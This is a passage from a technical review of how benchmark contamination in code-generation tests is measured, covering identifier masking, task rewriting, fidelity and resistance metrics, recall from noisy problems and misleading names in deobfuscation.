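A larger uncertainty is that the "unseen" tasks were unseen only during fine-tuning. All the specifications are public, so Qwen's and Gemma's pretraining may have included them. Part of the drop on unseen tasks would then also be lost recall, and the true effect of changing the names would be smaller. This problem is probably limited for Qwen, since a larger model from the same family solved only 1 of 100 tasks when Bisharat and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning.

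Longer text could also have contributed to the drop. Random names split into more tokens, so an average masked specification had 1,630 tokens instead of 1,457, and the Qwen copies' answers were limited to 1,024. But on the 43 tasks where no answer reached the limit, the estimated drop from random names was larger, at 9.8 points (3.7 to 16.3). These were mostly shorter specifications, on which the models may have succeeded more often to begin with, so their scores had more room to fall.

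The researchers also trained a second pair of Qwen copies on the test specifications as plain files without descriptions, which is closer to how contamination usually happens. Training on a file raised the score by only 2.7 points (−0.2 to 5.8), and changing the names lowered the score on unseen tasks by 0.4 points (−3.6 to 4.4).

The difference between 0.4 and 4.9 points suggests that these estimates are imprecise, because both pairs started from the same model, trained on the same 292 shared examples and attempted the same unseen tasks. The researchers trained each copy only once, and their intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between training runs. *ALIAS* is therefore better evidence that changing names can lower scores even when the model isn't recalling the task than it is for the size of the drop.

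### Recall of text that masking left unchanged

Few of the fine-tuned models' answers passed, which makes differences in score hard to measure. The researchers therefore also calculated the average log probability per token that each copy assigned to the reference specification, given its description. They then subtracted the unseen copy's average from the seen copy's.

| Gain in average log-likelihood from training on the task | Original names | Random names | Reduction (95% interval) |
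|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all tokens | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) |
| Qwen, tokens outside the replaced names | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 (0.06 to 0.09) |
| Gemma, all tokens | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) |

With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.34 means that training on a task made each token of its specification about 40% more probable on average. With random names, the increase was about 20%. Masking therefore removed about half of the gain in both model families, and for Qwen it reduced the gain in all 110 tasks tested.

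Part of this drop is unsurprising, because a copy that has learned to expect `BarrierProperty` gets no benefit when the text contains `Bvwcdylhaazalut`. The second row is more informative because it covers only text that masking didn't change, such as keywords and operators. The gain there still fell by almost a quarter, and it fell in 101 of 110 tasks.

The original names seem to have helped the seen copy recall the text around them. Strange names could also make that text harder for any model to predict, but the unseen copy received the same masked text, so subtracting its result should remove most of that effect. The finding supports Le and colleagues' proposal that familiar names trigger memorised output, and it comes from models whose exposure to the tasks is known.

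In the same row, about three-quarters of the gain remained, so most of the memory of a specification's structure didn't depend on its names.

The copies trained on plain files showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Their gain fell by 0.08 on all tokens (0.07 to 0.10) and by 0.04 outside the replaced names (0.03 to 0.05). They had clearly retained something from the files even though their scores had barely improved, so training can make a specification more familiar to a model without enabling it to write a correct one.

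### Light training and a small benchmark

The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, so their models probably memorised less than they would have under full training. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers and looked for copied passages in its output. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training set, more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's samples paraphrased one of the papers. With LoRA, copying stayed close to zero. A model that learned a specification through full training might therefore lose more under masking than the fine-tuned copies in *ALIAS* did.

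On the other hand, those copies saw each task three times just before the test, while a commercial model may have been trained on a public file only once, early in a very long training run. *Hubble* (2025) trained models from scratch and inserted test questions into the training data at random, from 0 to 256 times each. A single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets. But memorisation was weaker when the rest of the training data was five times larger, and it faded when the questions appeared only in the first quarter of training. The recall effect measured in *ALIAS* could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect in a commercial model.

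*Hubble* also found that recall can depend on how a question is presented. On one test set, WinoGrande, models did worse on questions they had seen in a different format than on questions they had never seen. Earlier exposure to a task can evidently hurt performance when the format changes, which would make scores drop further after masking even if the new names were no harder to understand. However, those questions were in English, and *Hubble* didn't test masked code.

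Having only 90 tasks limits every result in *ALIAS*. With pass rates between 7% and 23% for the fine-tuned models, an effect of 3 or 4 points is hard to distinguish from zero. More TLA+ tasks would be difficult to find because the researchers had already used most of the suitable public specifications in *TLA+-Bench*.

The hidden names are also partly specific to that benchmark. *ALIAS* compared four public TLA+ benchmarks, and the other three didn't require any name that the task left out. Opus's 10-point drop is therefore a poor guide to the effect of masking elsewhere in TLA+, although the tests in SWE-bench Verified have a similar fault.

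Stronger systems would give more precise results because they would pass more tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists two newer models in the Opus line. The models in *ALIAS* also had to write each specification in one go, without running SANY or TLC, whereas agents can check and correct their work. SIGOPS reports that Specula, an agent built for TLA+, got full marks on the SysMoBench benchmark for matching the real system's behaviour and satisfying its required properties.

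## Language models that rewrite the whole task

Renaming identifiers leaves most of a task unchanged. In *ALIAS*, the masked descriptions still explained in plain English what each system did. A language model can go further and rewrite the description, the story around the problem or the code. What a test can detect with the rewritten task depends on whether the correct answer stays the same.

The login function from earlier should return users with at least `min_logins` logins. A rewrite that keeps the answer might ask for library members who have borrowed at least a given number of books. The original code, with its `>=`, still works, so a model that recognises the original task can pass from memory. A rewrite that changes the answer might keep almost every word but ask for users with fewer than `min_logins` logins, so that a model that repeats the remembered `>=` fails.

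### Changing one part of the solution

*Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Memorize or Generalize?*) uses rewritten tasks that need a different answer from the original. It defines harmful memorisation as a model solving the original task but failing a version with different logic, with failed code that still closely resembles the original solution. Similar code alone doesn't count, because correct programs share many standard patterns. The definition doesn't refer to training data, so it also covers a model that falls back on a habit learned from other programs.

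To produce each new task, they start from the solution:

1. GPT-5 changes one element of the reference solution's logic and keeps the function's inputs the same.
2. It writes a description of the changed code, staying close to the original wording.
3. It checks that the description fits the code and that the difficulty is similar, and the researchers run the new solution against new tests.
4. Four Python programmers review every pair of tasks and send back those that most of them reject.

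One original task is to write a function that converts a number to binary, so 8 becomes `1000`. In the changed version, the function must return the bits in reverse order, so 8 becomes `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original task but failed the changed version.

A model that repeats the old solution would still pass after renaming, but on the changed task that solution gives `1000` and fails. Le and colleagues' test with new inputs works on a similar principle, except that the program stays the same and only its output changes.

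### The Harmful Memorization Index

Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements into one score. The first is how closely the model's answers to the changed tasks resemble the original solutions, averaged over the code's text and its syntax tree. The second is the share of its original score that the model loses:

relative drop = max(0, 1 − score on changed tasks / score on original tasks)

index = average similarity × relative drop

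The relative drop in score and the similarity both run from 0 to 1, and the index is high only if both are high. Qwen2.5-32B scored 44.0% on the original BigCodeBench tasks and 27.0% on the changed ones, a relative drop of 0.39. With an average similarity of about 0.30, its index was 0.11.

The similarity part is hard to interpret. The new solution differs from the old one in a single element, so even a correct answer to the new task should look much like the old solution. A model that understands the change but makes an unrelated mistake can therefore get the same similarity score as one that repeats the old code. The index also multiplies averages that may come from different tasks. Zhang and colleagues address this with a second version that counts similarity only where a model solved the original task and failed the changed one, but nearly correct answers still score as similar to the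 old solution. It would be more direct to run each failed answer against the original tests, since an answer that passes them solves the old problem.

### Results by model

The table shows the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on MBPP+, which has 378 short exercises, and on the 1,140 harder tasks of BigCodeBench.

| Model size | MBPP+, original → changed | Index | BigCodeBench, original → changed | Index |
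|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.2% → 29.4% | 0.072 | 9.5% → 3.3% | not given |
| 1.5B | 57.7% → 45.5% | 0.060 | 22.8% → 9.6% | 0.144 |
| 3B | 62.4% → 56.1% | 0.019 | 31.3% → 16.5% | 0.140 |
| 7B | 68.5% → 62.7% | 0.024 | 38.0% → 19.7% | 0.130 |
| 14B | 70.4% → 67.5% | 0.011 | 39.0% → 24.6% | 0.084 |
| 32B | 75.1% → 77.3% | 0 | 44.0% → 27.0% | 0.114 |

Larger models generally score lower on the index, although studies of word-for-word recall usually find that larger models memorise more. Both findings can be true, because a model can memorise the old solution and still detect that the task has changed. On BigCodeBench, however, even the 32B model lost almost 39% of its score. Llama 4 Maverick lost 40% on BigCodeBench but only 3% on MBPP+.

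Scores also depended on the kind of change. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 64.0% to 48.8% when the new task altered a constraint, such as a threshold or the step of a loop. When the new task reversed the logic, for example by requiring the smallest value instead of the largest, its score rose from 72.1% to 80.9%.

As a control, the researchers had GPT-5 reword the original descriptions without changing the answers. The average relative drop was zero on MBPP+ and 5% on BigCodeBench, compared with 12% and 46% when the answers changed, so rewording alone explains little of the drop.

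Explanations other than memorisation remain possible. The changed BigCodeBench tasks needed new tests, which may be stricter, although the changed MBPP+ tasks reuse the original test inputs. Reversed binary is also a less common request than ordinary binary, so a model that had never seen MBPP might still write the usual conversion. Running the same procedure on held-out tasks would show how often that happens.

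### Copying solutions and rewarding correct ones

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of training a model further: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce reference solutions, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, here used to reward any code that passes all the tests. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the remaining 228 tasks. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

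| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Similarity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 37 | 0.19 | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 35 | 0.41 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 61 | 39 | 0.22 | 0.080 |

Fine-tuning raised the index by a factor of 2.5, yet the model solved only two fewer changed tasks than before. Most of the increase came from similarity, which doubled. A model trained on some of BigCodeBench's reference solutions learns to write in their style, so its code will look more like all the reference solutions, including those it wasn't trained on.

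The researchers point out that the test tasks were not in the fine-tuning data, so the higher index can't come from memorising them during that training. They suggest that the model relied more on learned patterns or adapted less well to changed requirements. The counts give little support for weaker adaptation, and they are too close to show that PPO is better. Two Qwen models showed the same contrast between the training methods.

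### New stories with the same answer

Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, keep the answer and change the story. Their system uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four roles:

1. One proposes settings, such as banking or healthcare, and the system picks one at random.
2. Another gives each input a meaning in that setting.
3. A third rewrites the description to match.
4. A fourth checks that the new description keeps the original problem and that the reference solution still solves it. If not, the system tries again.

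One original task is to split a string into words at commas or spaces. In the new version, a developer of a recommendation system has to split a user's post into words to find keywords. With 50 settings and 50 sets of meanings for each, every task has 2,500 possible combinations. The chance that ten versions of a task include a repeated combination is about 1.8%, so a model is unlikely to have trained on the exact version it receives.

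To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 models on the benchmark. They then measured the chance that a model would succeed at least once in three attempts, given either the original description each time or a different story each time.

| Model | Original description, before → after the leak | New stories, before → after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 82% | 17% → 13% |
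| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% → 88% | 31% → 24% |

The memorised solutions would also have worked for the new stories, but the models didn't use them. For models of this size, the new stories seem to have blocked recall almost completely. The scores also fell below their starting level, probably because the fine-tuning damaged the models' general ability. A contaminated model's score on a masked benchmark can therefore be too low as well as too high.

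The six models tested without a deliberate leak also scored 4 to 11 points lower on the new stories. Those models may already have seen the public originals. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some stories contain too much information and could confuse a reader. About 5% of a hand-checked sample didn't match the original problem, and that share rose to 17% when the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku did the rewriting.

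*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) attributes a similar fall to the model's reliance on recognising familiar wording. After the researchers rewrote LiveCodeBench problems without changing the algorithms, Gemini's scores fell in all five programming languages they tested. Without a measure of how hard the new wording is, the scores could also have fallen because the rewritten problems are harder to understand.

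### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, propose two measures for judging any altered benchmark. Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change. Contamination resistance is the share of altered questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original benchmark. If *H* is the share of questions on which two sets of results differ, then:

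fidelity = 1 − *H*(clean model on original, clean model on altered)

resistance = 1 − *H*(clean model on altered, contaminated model on altered)

They compare individual questions because totals can mislead. In their example, a clean model gets the first two of five original questions right, and the contaminated model gets the last two altered questions right. The middle row below is invented to complete the calculation.

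| Model and version | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Clean model, altered | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |
| Contaminated model, altered | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |

The first two rows differ on Q2 and Q5, so fidelity is 60%. The last two differ on Q1 and Q4, so resistance is also 60%. Accuracy is the same in every row, so on its own it could wrongly suggest that the alteration worked perfectly.

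Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of altering questions on ten open models that had passed three checks for contamination. They then contaminated each model, either mildly, with the benchmark mixed into other data, or intensively, with the benchmark alone. None of the five benchmarks involved code. They covered school science, general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics and questions about fictional subjects. These are some of the results on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, after mild contamination:

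| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% |
| Synonyms for some words | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Six answer-preserving changes combined | 68.6% | 90.1% |
| New question that requires analysis of the same topic | 66.6% | 97.0% |

No answer-preserving method significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks. Generating new questions did so on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it, but greatly reduced fidelity. A rewrite meant to preserve the answer can also fail to do so. One method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

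Fidelity would also be a useful check on Zhang and colleagues' changed tasks. Their reviewers judged the two versions similarly difficult in 91% of MBPP+ pairs and 79% of BigCodeBench pairs, but a clean model's results would show whether both versions are equally hard for a model.

### Applying the measures to names

Renaming lowers fidelity when the new names make a program harder to understand, and resistance is lower when the model can still recall the original. Opaque names should reduce fidelity more when a model has to read the code closely. Natural names should do better if they are accurate, but close synonyms may leave enough cues to lower resistance. Synonyms gave only a small gain on MMLU, which is a reason for caution, although masking code usually replaces a larger share of the text.

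*ALIAS* provides rough upper limits on fidelity and resistance for random names. Qwen's score on unseen tasks fell by 4.9 points. With one pass-or-fail result per task, at least 4.9% of the results must have changed, so fidelity was at most 95.1%. Training on a task still raised its masked score by 4.2 points, which limits resistance to 95.8%. Fidelity and resistance could both be much lower, because gains and losses on different tasks cancel out in an average. The trained copies never attempted tasks with natural names, so there is no matching estimate for natural names.

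Two other studies deliberately contaminated code models but changed more than names. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, trained a small Qwen model on CRUXEval for 20 rounds, which roughly tripled its score. When they randomised names, rewrote loops and replaced numbers with arithmetic, such as `7 - 2` for `5`, almost none of the gain remained. On seven models that they hadn't contaminated, random names alone lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points, while replacing the numbers lowered them by 9 to 25. The second range is less reliable, because the study seems to compare scores on the 455 functions that contained suitable numbers with the original score on all 800.

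*RustMizan* (2026) tests whether models can find the faulty lines in Rust programs with known security flaws. Training three open models on the benchmark raised their scores by 47 to 72 points, and semantics-preserving changes to the programs, including renaming, removed most or all of that gain. The same changes lowered the scores of four leading models by an average of only 0.5 points. Together these results suggest high resistance and high fidelity, though the average hides a fall of 3.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a rise of 5 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. The test also works partly by changing the correct answer, because some of the changes move the faulty lines and a model that had memorised the old line numbers would still give them.

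Measuring fidelity on code also requires repeated runs. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would get the same result on only half of them across two runs, so the fair baseline is that agreement rate instead of 100%. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, Sun and colleagues suggest correlating the two sets of results. But if a mask lowered the success rate on every task by 10 percentage points, the correlation would still be perfect and wouldn't reveal the drop.

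## When a model recognises masked code

If masking doesn't lower a model's score, the model may have worked out the answer both with and without masking, or it may have recognised the program despite the new names and remembered the answer.

### Clues that survive renaming

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, call a renamed copy a Type-2 clone, the standard term for code that differs from another piece only in its names, literal values, comments and layout. Their example is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. The copy renames the variables `total` and `i` to `s` and `j` but keeps the same statements in the same order. They argue that tests for training data should count such copies as matches, and report that such changes make existing detection methods less accurate.

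A model can identify a well-known program from this structure and from anything else the mask leaves unchanged. For example, SHA-256 starts from eight fixed numbers, so a function that contains them is easy to identify whatever its variables are called. Error messages are often unique to one project, and a sequence of calls to an external library can be distinctive too.

Models can sometimes recall details of a task without seeing any code. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of a Django task, the model reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5, given a task's ID and a short summary, quoted a comment from Astropy's code word for word. The models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* also recalled parts of fixes without access to the repository. Masking the code but not the task text would not have prevented any of this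 recall.

### Solving unreadable tasks

In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) damaged programming problems until people could no longer understand them, then asked five models to solve them. They used 20 old problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and 20 that appeared there in March 2025. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, which all came out before the newer problems.

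The researchers damaged the text in three ways, each at ten rates up to a maximum of 1.0:

- **Typos:** they simulated human typing errors.
- **Deletions:** they removed random words.
- **Truncation:** they cut off the text after a certain point.

A solution had to pass all the problem's example tests, usually two or three. One truncated problem read only "Given a signed 32-bit integ", and all five models correctly wrote a function that reverses the digits of an integer. In another problem, typos had garbled nearly every word, but the required running time, O(log (m + n)), was still legible. Several models identified the problem as finding the median of two sorted arrays.

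| Average of the five models | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the undamaged text | 61% | 33% |
| Relative fall at a rate of 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
| Rate at which half the score is lost | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.06 |
| Attempts solved at rates above 0.7 | 122 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

For comparison, four researchers with strong coding skills looked at samples without trying to solve them, and judged that they couldn't understand any problem damaged at a rate above 0.5.

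The new problems were harder even before the damage, but that doesn't explain the last row. On the old problems, the models kept about 22% of their original score at the highest rates. If they had kept the same share on the new problems, they would have succeeded in about 65 of the 900 attempts.

Although there were 900 attempts, each set has only 20 problems, so a few easily recognised ones could account for many of the successes. The old problems were the first 20 in a popular LeetCode collection, so models had probably seen them far more often than a typical benchmark task. Sendyka and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences between the sets.

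A model might also be very good at repairing damaged text. To test this, the researchers wrote a new problem that resembled the median problem but asked which of two joined arrays was longer. All five models solved it when the text was intact. When the text was damaged, three mistook it for the median problem and two gave unrelated answers. The damage therefore seems to have led models to answer a familiar problem instead of the one they were given.

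In a similar test without added noise, all five gave the median solution to a problem that asked for two separate medians. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt contained an unfinished sentence about running time, and a model could reasonably have treated the whole text as a faulty copy of the original.

### When success is the sign of memory

Masking normally leaves enough information to solve the task, so a capable model should still succeed, and only a fall in score suggests memorisation. Heavy noise removes that information, so a model without prior knowledge should fail, and success suggests memorisation.

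A simple model shows how both tests can be right. Suppose a model has a probability *w* of working out a task. If it has seen the task before, it also has an independent probability *r* of recalling the answer. Then:

score on unseen tasks = *w*

score on seen tasks = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

Masking can lower both *w* and *r*, but not necessarily at the same rate. These numbers are invented:

| Change to the task | Score on unseen tasks (*w*) | Chance of recall (*r*) | Score on seen tasks |
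|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| New names | 55% | 30% | 68.5% |
| Half the text unreadable | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Nearly all the text unreadable | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Renaming identifiers lowers the model's score by 5 points on unseen tasks and 11.5 on seen ones. A masking test measures that extra loss on seen tasks. But the model still scores 13.5 points higher on seen tasks after renaming, because some recall survives, as did part of the likelihood gain from training in *ALIAS*.

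With half the text unreadable, the model keeps half its original score on seen tasks but only a third on unseen ones. At the last level, every success comes from recall. Scores on seen tasks can therefore fall faster at first, and more slowly later, than scores on unseen ones. In Sendyka and colleagues' experiment, however, scores fell more on unseen tasks even at low noise rates, probably because even a little noise removes information the model needs.

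The formula also shows why masking reveals little about very strong models. If *w* is 95%, reducing recall *r* from 50% to zero lowers the score only from 97.5% to 95%.

The same reasoning applies in mathematics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any of 100 problems from the newer LiveMathBench exactly. But when given 80% of the text, Qwen completed five of these newer problems exactly. An exact match is therefore good evidence of memorisation only if the model is given too little text to guess the rest.

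Researchers disagree about how small changes to memorised code affect a model's output. Djiré and colleagues assumed that even a small change stops a model from giving a memorised answer. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) assumes that a model's completions stay more stable on code from its training data than on unseen code. Either can be true, depending on whether the change removes the cue the model relies on. Comparing seen and unseen tasks at several levels of masking avoids having to assume either.

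### Guessing a name or remembering it

Another way to check whether a model recognises masked code is to ask it for the original names. *More Context, Mixed Results* did this with 51 Java projects to see how well models could help people understand disguised software. Three obfuscators, tools that make programs hard to read, had replaced the names of classes, methods and fields (the variables that belong to a class or object) with short strings such as `a`.

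The researchers wanted models to infer the names rather than recall them, so they chose projects newer than two of the models, Qwen3-30B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and rejected any that seemed to continue or copy older ones. They also searched OLMo's training data, which its developers publish, for exact copies. They found no complete files, but new projects can contain old code, and they removed 188 to 249 matching methods from each obfuscator's set of about 58,000. The third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came out in July 2026 and may have been trained on some of the projects.

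Each model saw one method, with the replaced names marked, and proposed the originals. The table shows the share it recovered exactly.

| Extra code shown | Qwen | OLMo | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 4.63% | 9.86% |
| Outline of the class | 7.49% | 6.32% | 13.50% |
| Whole class | 8.35% | 6.47% | 15.77% |
| Whole class and directly connected methods | 8.42% | 6.46% | 16.42% |
| Related code found by a search | 5.79% | 5.48% | 14.31% |
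| One or two look-ups chosen by the model | 5.90% | 5.31% | 12.09% |

Most of the benefit of the extra code came from seeing the class. Fields were the easiest to recover, and DeepSeek got 32.93% of them right when given code found by a search. But when DeepSeek had to spot which names the obfuscator had replaced, showing it the whole class lowered its score by 16 to 20 points.

An exact match can come from inference or recall. In one example, Qwen was given a method called `g` that returns whether a file can be read. It recovered `isReadable`, `getFile` and `path`, and proposed `logger` where the original was `log`. A programmer could have guessed these names from the library calls that remained. But Spring, a popular Java framework, has long contained a very similar method called `isReadable`, so Qwen may have memorised it.

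OLMo's results are the best guide to how well a model can infer masked names without recalling them, because the researchers could check its training data. It recovered at most 6.5% of the names. A much higher rate on a masked public benchmark would suggest recall, although a fair baseline would need new code in the same language, masked the same way. DeepSeek's higher scores could come from greater skill or from earlier exposure to the code.

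Unusual names are stronger evidence of memorisation. One of the Java projects has a class called `PazZombie`, a name that a model is unlikely to infer from the masked code unless it survives in a text string. Researchers can check any masked benchmark by searching a model's answers for original names that the masked task didn't show. They would need to run the same search on held-out tasks to learn how often a model guesses such names by chance.

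The researchers also tested, on 100 methods, which remaining clues help the models infer names. They scored on a 100-point scale how close Qwen's and OLMo's names were in meaning to the originals. Encrypting the text strings changed the scores by less than half a point, while rewriting the order in which the code runs lowered them by 1.7 to 2.6 points. Structure therefore seems to help more than strings when the project is unfamiliar.

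### Wrong names that persist

A model can also rely too much on a replacement name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave wrong names to parts of a JavaScript program that arranges a network diagram by simulating physical forces. The force that pushes points apart became `attraction`, and the setting that slows them down became `amplification`. An obfuscator then encoded the names and scrambled the code, and Claude Opus 4.6 had to make it readable again.

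| Request to Claude | Runs with `attraction` in the code | Runs with `amplification` in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the program | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh version from scratch | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Telling Claude to check the names didn't help. Claude kept both wrong names in all nine runs with such instructions, including three where it was told that the names might be deliberately false. Yet Claude often understood the code. In 15 of 17 runs, it described the operation correctly in a comment or explanation while using a wrong name in the code. For example, it wrote a comment about repulsion beside a variable called `attraction`.

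Wrong names also survived in all five runs on a second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid. The evidence is limited because one person, who knew which names were wrong, designed the tests and judged the comments, and nearly all the runs used one model. In a few single trials with readable code, Claude corrected the wrong names. Most masked benchmarks use readable code, so the risk may be smaller there.

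Keeping a wrong name isn't always a mistake, either. A model repairing a bug is supposed to leave existing names alone. Keeping the name is a problem when the model acts on its false meaning, as probably happened with some of the misleading names in ClassEval-Obf, or when the score depends on the wording of the model's answer.

For natural names, accuracy therefore matters more than plausibility. Reviewers should look especially for names that reverse a meaning, because a reversed name such as `attraction` can still fit a physics program. Guzmán Lorenzo's results also suggest that asking the rewriting model to double-check its names may not be enough. It may work better to show the model the code with placeholders, ask for names based on what the code does, and reject any that match the originals.

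A model may also recognise masked code more easily when all the replacement names come from one unrelated field. When every replacement came from engineering, Claude restored the correct names in all five runs. It kept `combustion` as the name for repulsion in all five runs when the other replacements were equally unrelated to the program and to one another.
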